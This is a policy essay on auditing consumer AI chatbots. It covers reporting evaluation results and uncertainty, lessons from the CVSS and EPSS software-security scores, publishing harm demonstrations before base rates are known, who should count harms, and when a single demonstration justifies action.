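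Outside auditors should borrow two ideas from McCaslin and colleagues. First, they give a report full marks on one criterion only if it states which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the testers chose those scores beforehand. In their example, the testers register in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. Second, when details are too dangerous to publish, the developer gives them to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen them. This would suit the prompts that GAO withheld.

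However, these criteria measure only how well a developer reports a test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report could meet them all even if the test was badly flawed.

A report should also state which accuracy an interval describes. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a separate publication on statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all the similar questions the benchmark might have included. The interval for the wider set is larger because it includes the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. Neither accuracy figure is a base rate, because even the wider set contains questions like those in the benchmark, not the questions that people ask.

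*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the auditing institute AVERI, proposes that audits of whole companies have levels of assurance, secure access to company information, and ongoing checks. A level of assurance describes how far readers can trust an audit. It doesn't measure how often a chatbot harms someone, so even a very thorough audit would need to report its counts in something like the two-part form.

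### Severity and likelihood in software security

Security specialists have long rated the seriousness of a flaw separately from the chance that anyone will exploit it. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains a public scoring system for each.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which dates from 2005, rates the severity of security flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on how an attacker would reach the flaw (such as over the internet or only with physical access), how complicated the attack is, and whether it needs special access or a mistake by the victim. It also depends on whether the attacker could read data, alter it or shut the system down.

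The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST has published since 2021, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Its statistical model is trained on records of past attacks and updates the estimates daily, using details such as whether working attack code is public.

Jay Jacobs and colleagues calculated in 2020 that attackers had exploited only 5–6% of the flaws published between 2009 and 2018. According to FIRST, about 3,900 of about 139,000 known flaws (2.8%) came under attack in October 2023.

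| Which flaws the team fixes | Number to fix | Share of attacked flaws fixed | Share of the work spent on attacked flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | About 80,000 | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | About 3,700 | 63% | 65% |

A team that looked only at severity would have wasted most of its effort. It could have saved a great deal of work by looking only at likelihood, but would then have left more than a third of the attacked flaws open, some of them possibly severe. These figures are three years old, and the share of flaws that attackers use may have changed since.

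AI evaluators have paid less attention to severity. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that an accuracy score treats an agent's failure the same whether it returns a result in the wrong format or deletes a company's database. The comment recommends that evaluators report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average. The form includes severity under scoring for the same reason.

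Chatbot flaws differ from software flaws in several ways. A software flaw has an identifier, usually works the same way on every affected copy of the program, and disappears when the maker patches it. A chatbot, however, may refuse a request nine times and grant it the tenth, and there is no settled way to decide whether two wordings of a request expose one flaw or two.

Attacks on software leave traces on the victims' networks, where security companies can record them without the software maker's help, and EPSS depends on these records. A harmful chatbot conversation usually leaves a record only with the user and the company that runs the chatbot, so outsiders could not build an equivalent of EPSS for chatbots without the logs.

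EPSS estimates the chance that somebody will attack through a flaw, not the share of users who will be harmed, so it isn't a base rate either. A flaw could score 95% because of attacks on a handful of businesses. EPSS also covers only attacks, so it leaves out cases like a teenager who is harmed by following a chatbot's bad diet advice.

### Publishing without a rate

Some people reasonably worry about auditors publishing an example of a failure before estimating how often it occurs. Readers tend to treat a vivid example as typical, and a company may lose customers before anyone has measured the rate, as X lost advertisers after the Media Matters report. Auditors can also choose which example to publish, and the most alarming one is seldom the most common. A regulator with a small staff might then spend a year on that failure while a less dramatic one hurts more people.

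But if auditors had to have a rate, a company could block any embarrassing result by refusing to provide its logs.

Forcing auditors to guess would be no better. Suppose the pharmacy's auditor knows that the chatbot gives unsafe advice in 60% of conversations like the script, but can only place the share of such conversations between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The overall rate could be anywhere from 6 to 600 in a million. The pharmacy would quote the low figure, and its critics would quote the high one.

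Security researchers have published software flaws for decades without first working out how many people attackers have harmed through them. They usually warn the maker and allow time for a repair before publishing. Google's Project Zero normally gives 90 days. AI auditors could give companies similar notice, and use the time to ask how many people the flaw has affected.

Auditors should be free to publish a demonstration without a base rate, provided they claim no more than it shows. One demonstration is enough to support the claim that "this chatbot can give a 13-year-old a starvation diet", but an auditor who writes that it "routinely gives" such diets needs to measure how often it does so.

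The unit of a reported rate also matters. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* tested four consumer chatbots in long conversations and found that roughly one in three attacks ended with the chatbot producing or helping to produce harmful content. A careful reader should see from the word "attacks" that this doesn't mean one in three ordinary conversations goes wrong. An auditor can make that misreading less likely by adding in the next sentence that nobody has measured how common those attacks are. Some newspapers will cut that sentence, which is a good reason to put the unit in the headline.

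### Who should supply the rate

Hardly anyone but the company could measure the rate of a rare harm. Estimating a rate of about one in 10,000 conversations to within 20% either way requires about 100 cases, which means grading about a million conversations. It is also fair to ask a company that dismisses a finding as rare to support that claim about its own product.

Some who study the problem want to write this into law. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy supports Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, partly because it would require companies to show that they meet minimum safety standards. *Supplementary Report* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, recommends mandatory transparency for AI chatbots to build up evidence and allow independent oversight. Neither recommendation would require publishing a particular rate, but a law of either kind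 could.

A duty to count would have drawbacks. A person or program would have to go through private conversations. A company could choose a narrow definition of harm, as Bejar accused Meta of doing. It might even keep fewer records to avoid having anything to count. And because a demonstration takes little work and a count may take much more, a hostile auditor could overwhelm a small firm with requests.

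It isn't always obvious which company should do the counting, either. The pharmacy has its customers' conversations, but its chatbot probably runs on a model from another company, which may not know that the users are customers of a pharmacy or how old they are. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. (NIST now uses "SI", for "super intelligence".)

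The methods are unsettled too. After three workshops and a review of research on monitoring AI systems in use, NIST (2026) noted repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. If every company invented its own method, readers could not compare the results.

On balance, the company that holds the logs should have to report how often the problem occurs, but only in limited circumstances, such as when an independent party has reproduced a demonstration of serious harm or when the company has said publicly that the problem is rare. The auditor or a regulator should define what counts as an occurrence, so that the company can't choose a definition that excludes the problem. Small firms could count occurrences in a modest sample of logs and report a wide interval.

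If the company refuses, the auditor should write "not measured; the company declined to provide a count".

### When a demonstration is enough to act on

Regulators and companies sometimes have to decide what to do before anyone has a rate. Whether they can act on a sound demonstration alone depends on the kind of harm and on how drastic the response would be. A workable rule would distinguish four cases:

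- If the law flatly prohibits the output, as it does with sexual images of children in many countries, one confirmed case is enough to require a fix.
- If the harm is severe and an attacker could bring it about on purpose, as with a plan for a bomb, the company should strengthen its safeguards without waiting for a rate.
- If the harm is severe and irreversible but would happen only by accident, as with a fatal dose of medicine, a demonstration justifies a cheap temporary measure while the company counts cases.
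- For other harms, such as rude replies or slightly slanted recommendations, the rate should come first.

Knowing the rate adds little to the decision in the first two cases. Any rate above zero is too high where the law tolerates no instances, and attackers can raise the rate whenever they like.

With accidents, the evidence needed depends on the cost of acting. Suppose the pharmacy could add a warning about two medicines for £500, and values preventing a death at £2 million. The warning is worth adding if it has more than a one-in-4,000 chance of preventing a death. Withdrawing the chatbot might cost £500,000, and would be worth it only if the chance were above one in four. The pharmacy can add the warning based on a demonstration alone, but should have an estimate of the rate before it withdraws the chatbot.

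One objection is that almost any powerful chatbot will fail some test involving a severe harm. All four platforms that GAO tested did. If every failure required action, regulators would constantly have to act, and companies with equally flawed products would escape because nobody had tested them. The rule therefore needs another condition for attacks: the chatbot must give an attacker help that isn't easily available elsewhere, which researchers call "uplift". NIST is seeking comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Until good measurements exist, people will disagree about which demonstrations meet this condition.

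Safeguards can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a filter on questions about explosives stops 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else, and one question in 100,000 comes from an attacker. For each attacker it stops, the filter will also turn away about 1,100 miners, chemistry students and crime novelists. The demonstration justifies doing something, but even for a severe harm, a company needs to know who asks such questions before it decides how much to block.

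If a regulator waits for a rate before acting on a common but milder harm, a company could avoid action by never measuring how often the harm occurs. To prevent this, the regulator could set a deadline, after which it would rely on the best outside estimate, such as one from donated chat histories, even if the estimate had a wide uncertainty interval.

People will also disagree about which harms are severe. Some would consider slanted recommendations in the weeks before an election as severe as a bomb plan, while others would call them a matter of taste. Measurement can't resolve that disagreement, so legislators should agree on the list of severe harms before a particular demonstration is in the news.
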